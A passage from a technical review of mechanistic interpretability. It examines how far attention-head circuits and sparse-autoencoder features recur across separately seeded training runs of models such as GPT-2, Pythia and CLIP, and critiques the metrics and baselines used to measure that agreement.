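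Arbitrary head numbering doesn't account for all the disagreement. Runs s271 and s256 share no head numbers, but each has two heads in layer 6 and two in layer 7, so matching heads within layers could raise their Jaccard index to as much as 0.80. Run s42 would still score 0 against every other run, because all its heads are in layer 0. Even if every possible same-layer match were good, the mean over the 15 pairs could not exceed 0.32.

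Two features of the experiment weaken this comparison. First, the boundary between selected and unselected heads is much clearer in some runs than in others. In s42, the participation ratios of the four selected heads changed by 20 to 23, and the next head's changed by 12. In s271 and s149, the selected heads' ratios changed by only 9 to 11, below the stated ceiling of 14 for heads left out. Second, the method used one fixed batch of examples, so the within-run agreement of these sets is unknown.

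Run s42 differs most from the rest. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes the six runs as sharing their hyperparameters, but the set-up lists one optimizer setting ($\beta_2 = 0.95$) for s42 alone. If the other runs used a different value, the layer-0 solution in s42 might come from that setting rather than from the seed.

### Removing one run's heads from another

Ablation supports the selection of heads in s42. At step 4,000, the model retrieved the code word 84% of the time. Removing the four selected heads cut this to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

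The effect comes more from the heads as a group than from any single head. Removing each head alone left accuracy at 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. The first figure, for head 0.3, equals the accuracy after removing a random set of layer-0 heads, so an importance vector based on single ablations would rank head 0.3 with the irrelevant heads. It is unclear whether head 0.3 belongs in the circuit, because no published ablation removes the other three heads while keeping it.

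*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports what happens when one run loses the heads selected in another:

| Heads removed | Accuracy in s271 (step 2,000) | Accuracy in s42 (step 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.526 | 0.843 |
| The four selected in s271 | 0.273 | 0.838 |
| The four selected in s42 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.518 | 0.844 |

Run s42 doesn't depend on the heads selected in s271. Removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered its accuracy only to 0.826. But removing the heads selected in s42 lowered s271's performance slightly more than removing s271's own selected heads, although the two sets share no heads (a Jaccard index of 0).

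*Spectral Probe-Circuits* interprets this as a shared core: both runs use the same four layer-0 heads, and s271 also uses later heads. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that head numbering is arbitrary in each run. Even if s271 had exactly four retrieval heads among the 16 in layer 0, the chance that they would have the same numbers as the other run's four is 1 in 1,820. It seems more likely that s271 is sensitive to losing almost any four heads from that layer, perhaps because later layers depend on their output.

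Removing four other layer-0 heads from s271 would test this, but the table has no such control. The random heads in the last row come from layers 6 and 7, so they don't show the effect of damaging layer 0. According to the caption of the paper's overview figure, removing another run's heads has no effect in any of the six networks, but the table shows a drop from 0.526 to 0.251. The table is more specific and probably more reliable.

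Run s271 also scored 66% on harder examples with longer gaps and distracting words, against 33% for s42. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* links this to the broader circuit in s271. With only two runs, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

### One pair of heads in each of five GPT-2 runs

Selecting heads by intervention gives a cleaner comparison. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied indirect object identification in five networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on the same data from different seeds. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, which changes the correct answer. They replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token of the first prompt with the same heads' outputs on the second prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the second prompt's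 answer a higher probability than the first's.

A set of heads is sufficient if this works on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs. He and colleagues tested every single head and every pair of heads. No single head was sufficient in any of the five networks, and exactly one pair was sufficient in each:

| Seed | Accuracy on the task | Sufficient pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
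| 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
| 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

When heads are matched by number, only seeds 81 and 777 overlap. They share head 8.7, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. The mean over the ten pairs of networks is 0.033, compared with 0.009 for random pairs of heads. As with the 51-million-parameter model, the layers that the heads occupy explain the excess. If heads were numbered randomly within those layers, the ten comparisons would produce 1.3 shared heads on average, and they produce one.

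The networks agree closely on which layers the heads are in. Each has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Same-layer matching could give the first four networks a Jaccard index of 1 with each other and 0.33 with seed 777, for a mean of 0.73. A random pair of heads includes one from layer 8 only 16% of the time, so it is unlikely that all five networks have one by chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because intervening at the last token favours later layers, where the model has already computed which name to produce.

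Judging by the layers, each pair could consist of one S-inhibition head and one name mover, although the layers alone don't establish this. In the original GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10.

The exhaustive search found only one sufficient pair of heads in each network, so the low score by head number can't come from the search picking different circuits out of several sufficient ones, at least for circuits of this size and at this threshold. However, the pairs for seeds 49 and 343 have success rates of 90.5% and 90.7%, within about one standard error of the 90% threshold. A slightly stricter threshold would give these seeds circuits of at least three heads.

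These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described because He and colleagues use a different criterion. They intervene only at the last token, which leaves out the heads that act earlier in the sentence. In OpenAI's own GPT-2 small, their smallest sufficient set has three heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), all of them S-inhibition heads from the published circuit. The two circuits have a containment of 1 but a Jaccard index of only 0.12, even though they describe the same network. Comparing a two-head set from one seed with the 26-head circuit would therefore reflect differences between the methods more than differences between the networks.

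### From one head to five

He and colleagues also analysed ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. At the end of training, the runs were between 91% and 99% accurate on indirect object identification, but the number of heads needed to carry the answer varied widely:

| Heads needed | Number of runs | Accuracy on the task | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
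| 1 | 2 | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| 2 | 4 | 96–99% | 61–89% |
| 3 | 3 | 91–99% | 24–75% |
| 5 | 1 | 97% | 29% |

The figures for one, two and three heads are exact, because He and colleagues ruled out every smaller set. In the remaining run, no pair is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set they found has five heads. A sufficient set of three or four heads might exist among the combinations they didn't try.

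Differences in circuit size alone limit agreement between runs. A one-head circuit and a five-head circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.20, however well their heads are matched. If the smaller circuit always lay inside the larger one, the mean index over the 45 pairs of runs would be 0.62.

Some of the variation in size comes from the threshold. In two of the two-head runs, the best single head succeeds on 86.5% and 88.9% of prompts, so lowering the threshold to 85% would turn both into one-head runs. But the threshold can't explain the whole range. In one run a single head succeeds on 99% of prompts, while in another the best head succeeds on only 24%. These two runs are 99.1% and 98.4% accurate, so the difference barely shows in their behaviour.

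Other tasks gave less variation. For subject–verb agreement and for choosing "she" or "he" after a name, the smallest sets found had two to four heads in every run. For induction, no run had a sufficient set of fewer than 12 heads. This is compatible with the smaller induction circuits, of 3 to 11 heads, that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found in several larger models, because the two criteria measure different things. Removing a few heads can destroy a behaviour even when transplanting those heads is not enough to control it.

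### Circuits that change within a run

The Pythia runs may not have settled on fixed circuits, although comparing their final networks assumes that they did. He and colleagues looked at 161 cases, across four tasks, in which a run's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points between one analysed checkpoint and the next. The smallest sufficient set changed in 83 of these cases, but the head ranked highest by average effect changed in only 21.

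The original run, for example, got 94% to 100% of the IOI prompts right at every analysed checkpoint between step 20,000 and step 143,000, when training ended. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set found changed 12 times. The run ended with five heads, but it would have counted as a one-head run if training had stopped at the peak.

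Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds may therefore be drift within each run. Comparing several late checkpoints of each run would help separate the two. If a network's circuit overlaps no more with its own circuit from 20,000 steps earlier than with the circuit from another seed, the low between-run score isn't specific to retraining.

Circuits can stay the same when training continues on new data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* took a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that had finished training on one collection of web text and trained it for 8,000 more steps on another. The same five heads passed the test for induction heads before and after, giving a Jaccard index of 1. Each head is tested separately and passes if its attention pattern is at least 50 times stronger than a uniform baseline. A smallest sufficient set is less stable, because a small change in one head's contribution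 can push the set below the threshold and bring in a different combination.

### Comparing every head instead of a circuit

The largest retraining study, by Bali and colleagues, covers 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations combine three depths (2, 4 and 8 layers), two numbers of heads, two optimizers, and the presence or absence of MLPs. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small. The study doesn't examine any particular behaviour.

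They scored each head in four steps. They compared its attention pattern on one prompt with that of a head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity, and averaged the result over 100 prompts. They then kept the best match in that layer and averaged over all the other runs. For head $i$ in run $m$, the stability score is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

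where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector.

Stability was lowest in the middle of the network. In a typical 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores slightly but left the pattern much the same. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though for middle-layer heads it was more often in a neighbouring layer.

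This is a useful warning for circuit research, because circuits for tasks like indirect object identification rely on heads in the middle and later layers. But the scores measure average similarity between patterns, not circuit overlap, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads reappear. Each layer profile also compares one reference network with all the others, so an unusual reference network would affect every comparison in the profile.

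### The missing baseline

Bali and colleagues don't report how high the score would be for unrelated heads. The answer is certainly well above zero. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token in a prompt can only attend to itself, so any two patterns have something in common. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

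$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, which they attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. At least some of the fall probably comes from how the score is calculated, since heads that do different jobs score 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50.

The same problem affects the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues also found that, within a single network, heads in the same early or late layer resemble one another, while those in the same middle layer are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will almost perfectly match a head in any other network whose heads share that pattern. A score near 1 in the first layer may therefore reflect how alike its heads are, without showing that individual heads recur.

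A natural baseline for each head is its best match among the other heads in the same layer of the same network. If the head's best match in another run is no closer than this, the score doesn't distinguish its counterpart from its neighbours. Relative to this baseline, heads in the middle layers could be easier to recognize across runs than heads in other layers, even though their raw scores are lower.

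### Weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues compared the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while leaving the quality of the models' predictions almost unchanged. The gain was small in the shallower models with MLPs.

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations reported for two-layer models cannot show how strong the relationship is, because two points always lie on a straight line.

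It is less certain that weight decay leads separate runs to the same solution. Smaller query weights tend to make attention more diffuse, and diffuse patterns look alike whatever the heads do. AdamW could therefore raise the score without making any head easier to find in a second run. The experiment is still the best evidence so far that an ordinary training choice affects between-run agreement. A baseline for each optimizer would show how much of the gain remains after accounting for diffuse attention.

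The residual stream, which collects the output of all the heads, appeared steadier across runs than the heads themselves. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how networks with different heads produce similar output. They measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks position the same prompts relative to one another. CKA ignores rotations and needs no matching of components. It is plausible that the residual stream varies little in shape between runs. But the heads were compared by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, which is a different scale, so a higher CKA score doesn't by itself mean closer agreement, and the size of the gap between the two scores isn't meaningful.

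### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

Low agreement would matter less if it were limited to heads that do very little. To test whether it was, Bali and colleagues removed each head of a reference network in turn and measured how much worse the network became at predicting text. Within each layer, they then correlated this drop in performance with the head's stability.

The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in later layers. A negative value means that the less stable heads matter more. In the paper's abstract, Bali and colleagues report this as a finding that unstable heads in deeper layers are more functionally important than their peers. In their lay summary for ICML 2026, they are more careful and limit the claim to some deeper layers.

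The cautious version fits the evidence better. With eight heads in a layer, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about 5% of the time, so small correlations in single layers mean little. The general trend is more informative, but it comes from removing heads one at a time, which can understate the importance of heads that can compensate for each other. The data do rule out the assumption that all the important heads are stable.

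Bali and colleagues removed heads only from the reference network, so their experiment gives no rank correlation between the importance vectors of two runs. Computing one would require repeating the ablations in a second network and pairing the heads using the matches they had already computed.

### Previous-token heads in nine seeds

Agreement looks better when networks are compared by whether each has some head that fills a given role. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several ways circuits in two networks can correspond. They may perform the same function, sit in the same position, develop at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

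Trott tested position and development on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. Trott measured the share of attention that a head gives to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

Trott recorded the highest value among all the heads in each network at 16 checkpoints. The curves were very similar across seeds. Strong previous-token attention appeared between about 500 and 2,000 training steps in networks of every size, and a single smooth curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the networks.

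The positions of these heads were much less consistent, especially between models of different sizes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a similar result for three language models, each of which had one head with far stronger previous-token attention than the rest. That head was in layer 6 of 12 in one model, layer 3 of 12 in another and layer 5 of 24 in the third. These models differ in size or training data as well as in seed.

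The agreement in timing is real but a weak form of replication. If every curve starts low and rises at about the same step, the training step alone will predict most of the variation. The curve also follows whichever head is strongest at the time, so it would look the same if one head took over from another halfway through. The finding about position is less secure than the one about timing. Trott got the same results for development, but not for position, with an alternative measure that divides a head's previous-token attention by its current-token attention.

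Larger models reached higher peaks, which Trott treats as a difference between sizes. Some of the difference may come from taking the maximum over more heads, since Pythia-410M has 384 and Pythia-160M has 144.

More specialized roles are harder to establish. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help the model use a clarifying word to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "marinated" before "lamb". In the main run of Pythia-14M, they found two heads in the same layer whose attention to the clarifying word grew as the model became better at telling the meanings apart. Removing these heads made the model worse at telling them apart. Rivière and Trott then repeated the developmental analysis across all the model's random seeds.

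In their original sentences, however, the clarifying word always comes immediately before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would also pass the test. When they put a phrase such as "kind of" between the two words, or used a verb as the clue, the heads in Pythia-14M were only partly robust. Several heads in the larger Pythia-410M were much more robust. The behavior that recurs across seeds in the small model could therefore partly be simpler attention to the previous word.

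## Agreement when the components are learned features

Everyone who studies GPT-2 small works with the same 144 attention heads, because the architecture defines them. Learned features, however, come from training a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, and another autoencoder trained on the same network will find a partly different set. A low Jaccard index between the feature circuits of two networks could therefore be due to differences between the networks, the autoencoders, or both.

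### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites an activation vector $h$, such as the residual stream at one token, as a weighted sum of a few directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its remaining score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The set of directions is called the dictionary. It usually has far more features than $h$ has dimensions, for example 32,768 for a 768-dimensional vector.

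A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest scores at each token and drops the rest. The older ReLU design drops only negative scores, but its training penalizes the sum of the remaining scores (an L1 penalty). Once an autoencoder has learned a dictionary of features, finding a circuit works much as it does for attention heads.

Dictionary training has many local optima, so the learned features depend on the random starting weights. Their order is as arbitrary as the numbering of heads, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features, even when both dictionaries describe the same network.

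### Separating the dictionary from the network

To separate the two sources of disagreement, a researcher can train several dictionaries on each network and extract a circuit with each dictionary. Five networks with three dictionaries each give 15 circuits and 105 pairs. In 15 of those pairs, both circuits come from the same network, so their average agreement shows how much disagreement the dictionaries cause on their own. That average acts as a ceiling for the other 90 pairs, much as within-run agreement does for heads.

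Suppose each circuit has 50 features. Circuits from two dictionaries of the same network share 20 features on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.25, and circuits from different networks share 15, for an index of 0.18. Circuits from different networks share three-quarters as many features as circuits from the same network, so most of the disagreement between them comes from the dictionaries.

The same matching rule has to apply to pairs of dictionaries from one network and pairs from separately trained networks, because different rules can give different match rates. Two dictionaries of one network describe the same space, so their features can be matched by the cosine between their decoder directions. Separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates, so their features have to be matched by when they activate on shared texts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg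 and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of increasing size on Google's Gemini text-embedding model. Of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary, 72.6% had a match in every larger dictionary by direction, but only 59.7% did by activation.

Each dictionary also needs its own seed, because shared initial weights raise agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained two dictionaries from the same initial weights on the same data in different orders. Of their features, 30% matched closely, compared with 20% for dictionaries with different initial weights. Paulo and Belrose point out that Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, used one seed throughout, which probably helped another team find matches between neighbouring layers.

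Peng and colleagues also compared Gemini with a different embedding model, using dictionaries of 131,072 features, and found about 11,000 matching pairs, or 8%. They measured agreement between seeds only for smaller dictionaries, and by direction, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 92% reflects a difference between the models.

### How many features two seeds share

Most seed comparisons retrain the dictionary on the same network, so they measure a ceiling on the agreement expected between independently trained networks. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They computed the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of features twice, once from the encoder vectors and once from the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both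 matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The Llama 3 8B dictionaries that shared only 30% had 131,000 features each. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, which makes the threshold less arbitrary. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one assignment barely changed the share.

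This limit also applies to circuits. If a circuit's 50 features are typical of the Pythia dictionary, about 21 of them have a counterpart in the other dictionary. Its Jaccard index with a 50-feature circuit from that other dictionary then can't exceed about $21/79 = 0.27$, even though both circuits describe the same network.

Even with nine dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing each time, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Some features evidently recur much more reliably than others.

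Some features that fail to recur are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, which responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, scored 0.85 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation.

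### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Small dictionaries are much more reproducible. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. They retrained it with five seeds, and an average of 93.3% of the features matched. These are the match rates at a cosine threshold of 0.7, with the Jaccard index that each rate would give for the dictionaries as a whole:

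| Study | Features | Matched | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% | 0.87 |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 91.8% | 0.85 |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87.0% | 0.77 |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 54.5% | 0.37 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 0.27 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | 0.18 |

The rows differ in model, data and matching details, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. Even within the Gemini dictionaries, $k$ doubled from 32 to 64 between the last two sizes. Paulo and Belrose varied the number of features and $k$ separately on Pythia-160M and found that overlap fell as either increased. Part of the drop from 87% to 55% may therefore come from the larger $k$.

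Although the percentage of Gemini features that match falls, the number rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues argue that a network's representations are built from a fixed set of true features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. In their larger dictionaries, common features were indeed more likely to persist as the size increased. This is good evidence that some features are reproducible, but it comes from embedding models and may not apply to the residual stream of a model that generates text.

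The smallest possible dictionary is not necessarily the best one for circuits. Two random sets of 5 features out of 15 have a Jaccard index of about 0.2, so a high score is weaker evidence that two circuits match than it would be with thousands of candidates. Small dictionaries also merge concepts that a circuit may need to distinguish.

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work on GPT-2 had reported that autoencoders trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their features, but it used ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

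Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises agreement, and so did Li. In Li's experiments on Pythia-70M, the match rate between seeds was still only 20% after 200 million activations, partly because the threshold was a strict 0.9. Dictionaries trained on many passes over 12,288 distinct activations had almost no matches, so the variety of the data probably matters as well as the number of steps. A comparison between networks should give every dictionary the same amount of training, or a difference in training time could look like a difference between the networks.

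### Different features, same subspace

A feature in one dictionary may have no match in a second because the second doesn't cover that part of the activation space, or because it represents the same part with different directions. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 features in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

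On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few features were close to that figure. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is well above the 42% for Pythia-160M, perhaps because the dictionary was half the size and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of runs. The directions of unstable features occupy a smaller part of the space than those of stable features. Their effective dimension is 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The leading directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features' directions in other runs.

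That overlap is limited evidence on its own because the subspace is large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variation in evenly spread directions. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions in one run. It worked about as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.73. If features reappear 75% of the time on average, at most a quarter can be absent from every other run, so labelling every feature unstable would have an F1 score of at most 0.40.

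A small example shows how this can lower a Jaccard index without any loss of shared content. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with perpendicular features $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and another uses

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3)$$

The three $b$ features are a rotation of the three $a$ features, and no $b$ has a cosine above 0.67 with any $a$. At a matching threshold of 0.7, a circuit made of the $a$ features and one made of the $b$ features therefore have a Jaccard index of 0, even though the two sets of features span the same space.

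Comparing the spans directly would reveal this. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the features of two circuits, each with $r$ dimensions, a simple score is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_A^{\top}U_B\rVert_F^2$$

which adds up the squared cosines between the two sets of vectors. It is 1 for identical spans, as in the example, and averages $r/d$ for random ones in a space of $d$ dimensions. For 50 dimensions out of 768, chance is only 0.065. The score supports a claim about a shared subspace but not a claim that both dictionaries contain a particular feature. For separately trained networks, it also requires aligning their activation spaces first.

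The unstable features in GPT-2 were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations mentioned fragments of words more often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable features still damaged the model's predictions much less.

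### When the top features are the least reproducible

This suggests that a circuit of the most important features should be more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, often found the opposite. They trained TopK dictionaries on ten language models and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's text predictions. They then checked whether each of the top 50 had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, anywhere in a dictionary trained from another seed.

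In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features were less likely than the average feature to have a match. In the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match. Even if the other three all had matches in the second run's top 50, the Jaccard index would be only $3/97 = 0.03$.

Over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 between importance and reproducibility in every model. The problem affects only the very top of the ranking, so it barely changes a correlation over thousands of features.

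The cause is a handful of extremely large values, known as massive activations, that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Because of them, 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction $v$, the first principal component. A dictionary can represent $v$ with one feature. It can also use two features that each point partly along $v$ and partly along some perpendicular direction $u$:

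$$d_1 = 0.5v + 0.87u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5v - 0.87u$$

When $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both active with a score of 1, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is $v$. Any other direction perpendicular to $v$ would work as well as $u$, so another seed will probably pick a different one. If that direction is also perpendicular to $u$, the other seed's features have a cosine of only 0.25 with $d_1$ and $d_2$. TopK training doesn't favor the single feature over the pair as long as the autoencoder stays within its limit of $k$, because that limit applies to the number of active features and not to the size of their scores.

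Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such partial features in each model, about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. The partial features rank high because removing one breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the part perpendicular to $v$ did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

An L1 penalty should discourage this arrangement, since the two features above need a total score of 2, while a single feature needs 1. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to the GPT-2 autoencoders, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. This effect probably explains part of the ReLU design's advantage in earlier seed comparisons.

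One fix that leaves the training objective unchanged is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised top-50 matching from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement over the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the fix improves matching among the top-ranked features but does not make features stable in general.

This study and the one by Gerasimov and colleagues both include GPT-2 but reach different conclusions about how important unstable features are. Averaging over a large group of unstable features can hide a few dozen very influential ones. Data preparation could also contribute to the difference, because normalizing the activations or leaving out the first token weakens the effect in some models.

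The problem may be smaller for task-specific circuits. Delisle and Tan set features to zero and measured the effect on general text, but for indirect object identification, researchers often replace a feature's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. Massive activations are probably similar on both prompts, so the features that represent them would change little and get low scores. With zero ablation, a low top-$k$ overlap is hard to interpret without first checking whether the top features point along the first principal component.

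### Features just below the cut-off

A feature can also have a good match in the other dictionary but be missing from the other circuit. Li studied this with attribution graphs, which estimate how features at one layer affect features at the next. Each graph is a matrix $W = EJD$, where $D$ is the earlier decoder, $J$ is the derivative of the network's block between the two layers, and $E$ is the later encoder. Each entry of $W$ is the rate at which a later feature's encoder score changes with an earlier feature's activation.

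Retraining the dictionaries changes $E$ and $D$ but not $J$. If every feature of seed A is a combination of features of seed B, so that $D_A = D_BM$ and $E_A = NE_B$, then

$$W_A = E_AJD_A = NE_BJD_BM = NW_BM$$

and one graph can be computed from the other without pairing any features. Li fitted $M$ and $N$ for six seeds of a 16,384-feature dictionary on Pythia-70M, allowing up to 32 features in each combination. The score is 1 minus the squared error of the computed graph, as a fraction of the true graph's squared size.

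Matching each feature to a single feature in the other dictionary scored 0.22, while matching it to a combination of features scored 0.57. The extra flexibility of combinations explains little of the gain, since they scored only 0.13 after a random rotation of one dictionary. Most of the information that one-to-one matching misses is therefore in the other dictionary, but spread over several features.

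Those scores cover every feature, but researchers usually look only at the features active at a given token, which here are the 32 with the highest scores. For seed A's active features, combinations drawn from all of seed B's graph scored 0.85, but the score fell to 0.47 when the combinations were limited to seed B's active features.

Much of the loss came from features that narrowly missed selection in seed B. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. But 10% is about 1,635 features per layer, roughly 50 times the number selected, so it includes many that were not really near misses.

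Even when a selected feature had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.9, the partner was selected at the same token only 84% of the time. At that rate, two sets of 32 features would have a Jaccard index of only about 0.72, even if every feature had such a partner. A circuit based on averages over many prompts should be less sensitive to these single-token decisions, but it also has a cut-off. Keeping the scores of unselected features makes it possible to tell which ones narrowly missed the cut-off and which play no part.

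### Ranking heads with retrained dictionaries

Unstable features can still give a stable ranking of larger components. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Writing in an image can mislead these models. For example, they may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if it has the word "Goose" on it.

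To find the attention heads that respond to text in images, researchers trained an autoencoder-like model with a separate set of features for each head. They scored each feature by the similarity among the images that activated it most strongly, then averaged the scores within each head. Features that respond to text tend to activate on images with little else in common, so heads that respond to text get low scores.

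Liu and colleagues retrained the dictionaries for the late layers of one CLIP model from two more seeds. The three rankings of heads had pairwise Spearman correlations of 0.997, 0.990 and 0.989, and the method selected the same heads each time. Averaging probably explains much of this stability, because each head has about a thousand features and many can change without moving the head's average. The result is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the dictionary seed, but weak evidence about whether individual features recurred.

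They also trained dictionaries twice on the image encoders of three models that answer questions about pictures, and selected heads separately for four test sets. For Gemma and Qwen, the two selections differed by at most one head. For InternVL, the Jaccard index fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest.

The method selected only about nine InternVL heads, so the index for a single layer changes in large steps. If one run selects two heads in a layer and the other selects three, sharing one head gives 0.25 and sharing two gives 0.67. Disabling the selected heads also had almost no effect on InternVL's accuracy. Liu and colleagues interpret the two results together as a sign that this model has no localized circuit. That is plausible, but it rests on one model, and an unstable selection could also have missed a circuit that exists.

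## Testing whether different circuits perform the same computation

Two networks can share few components and still solve a task the same way. Modular addition is the clearest example, because researchers know the algorithm well enough to say which parts of it change between training runs.

### Addition on a circle

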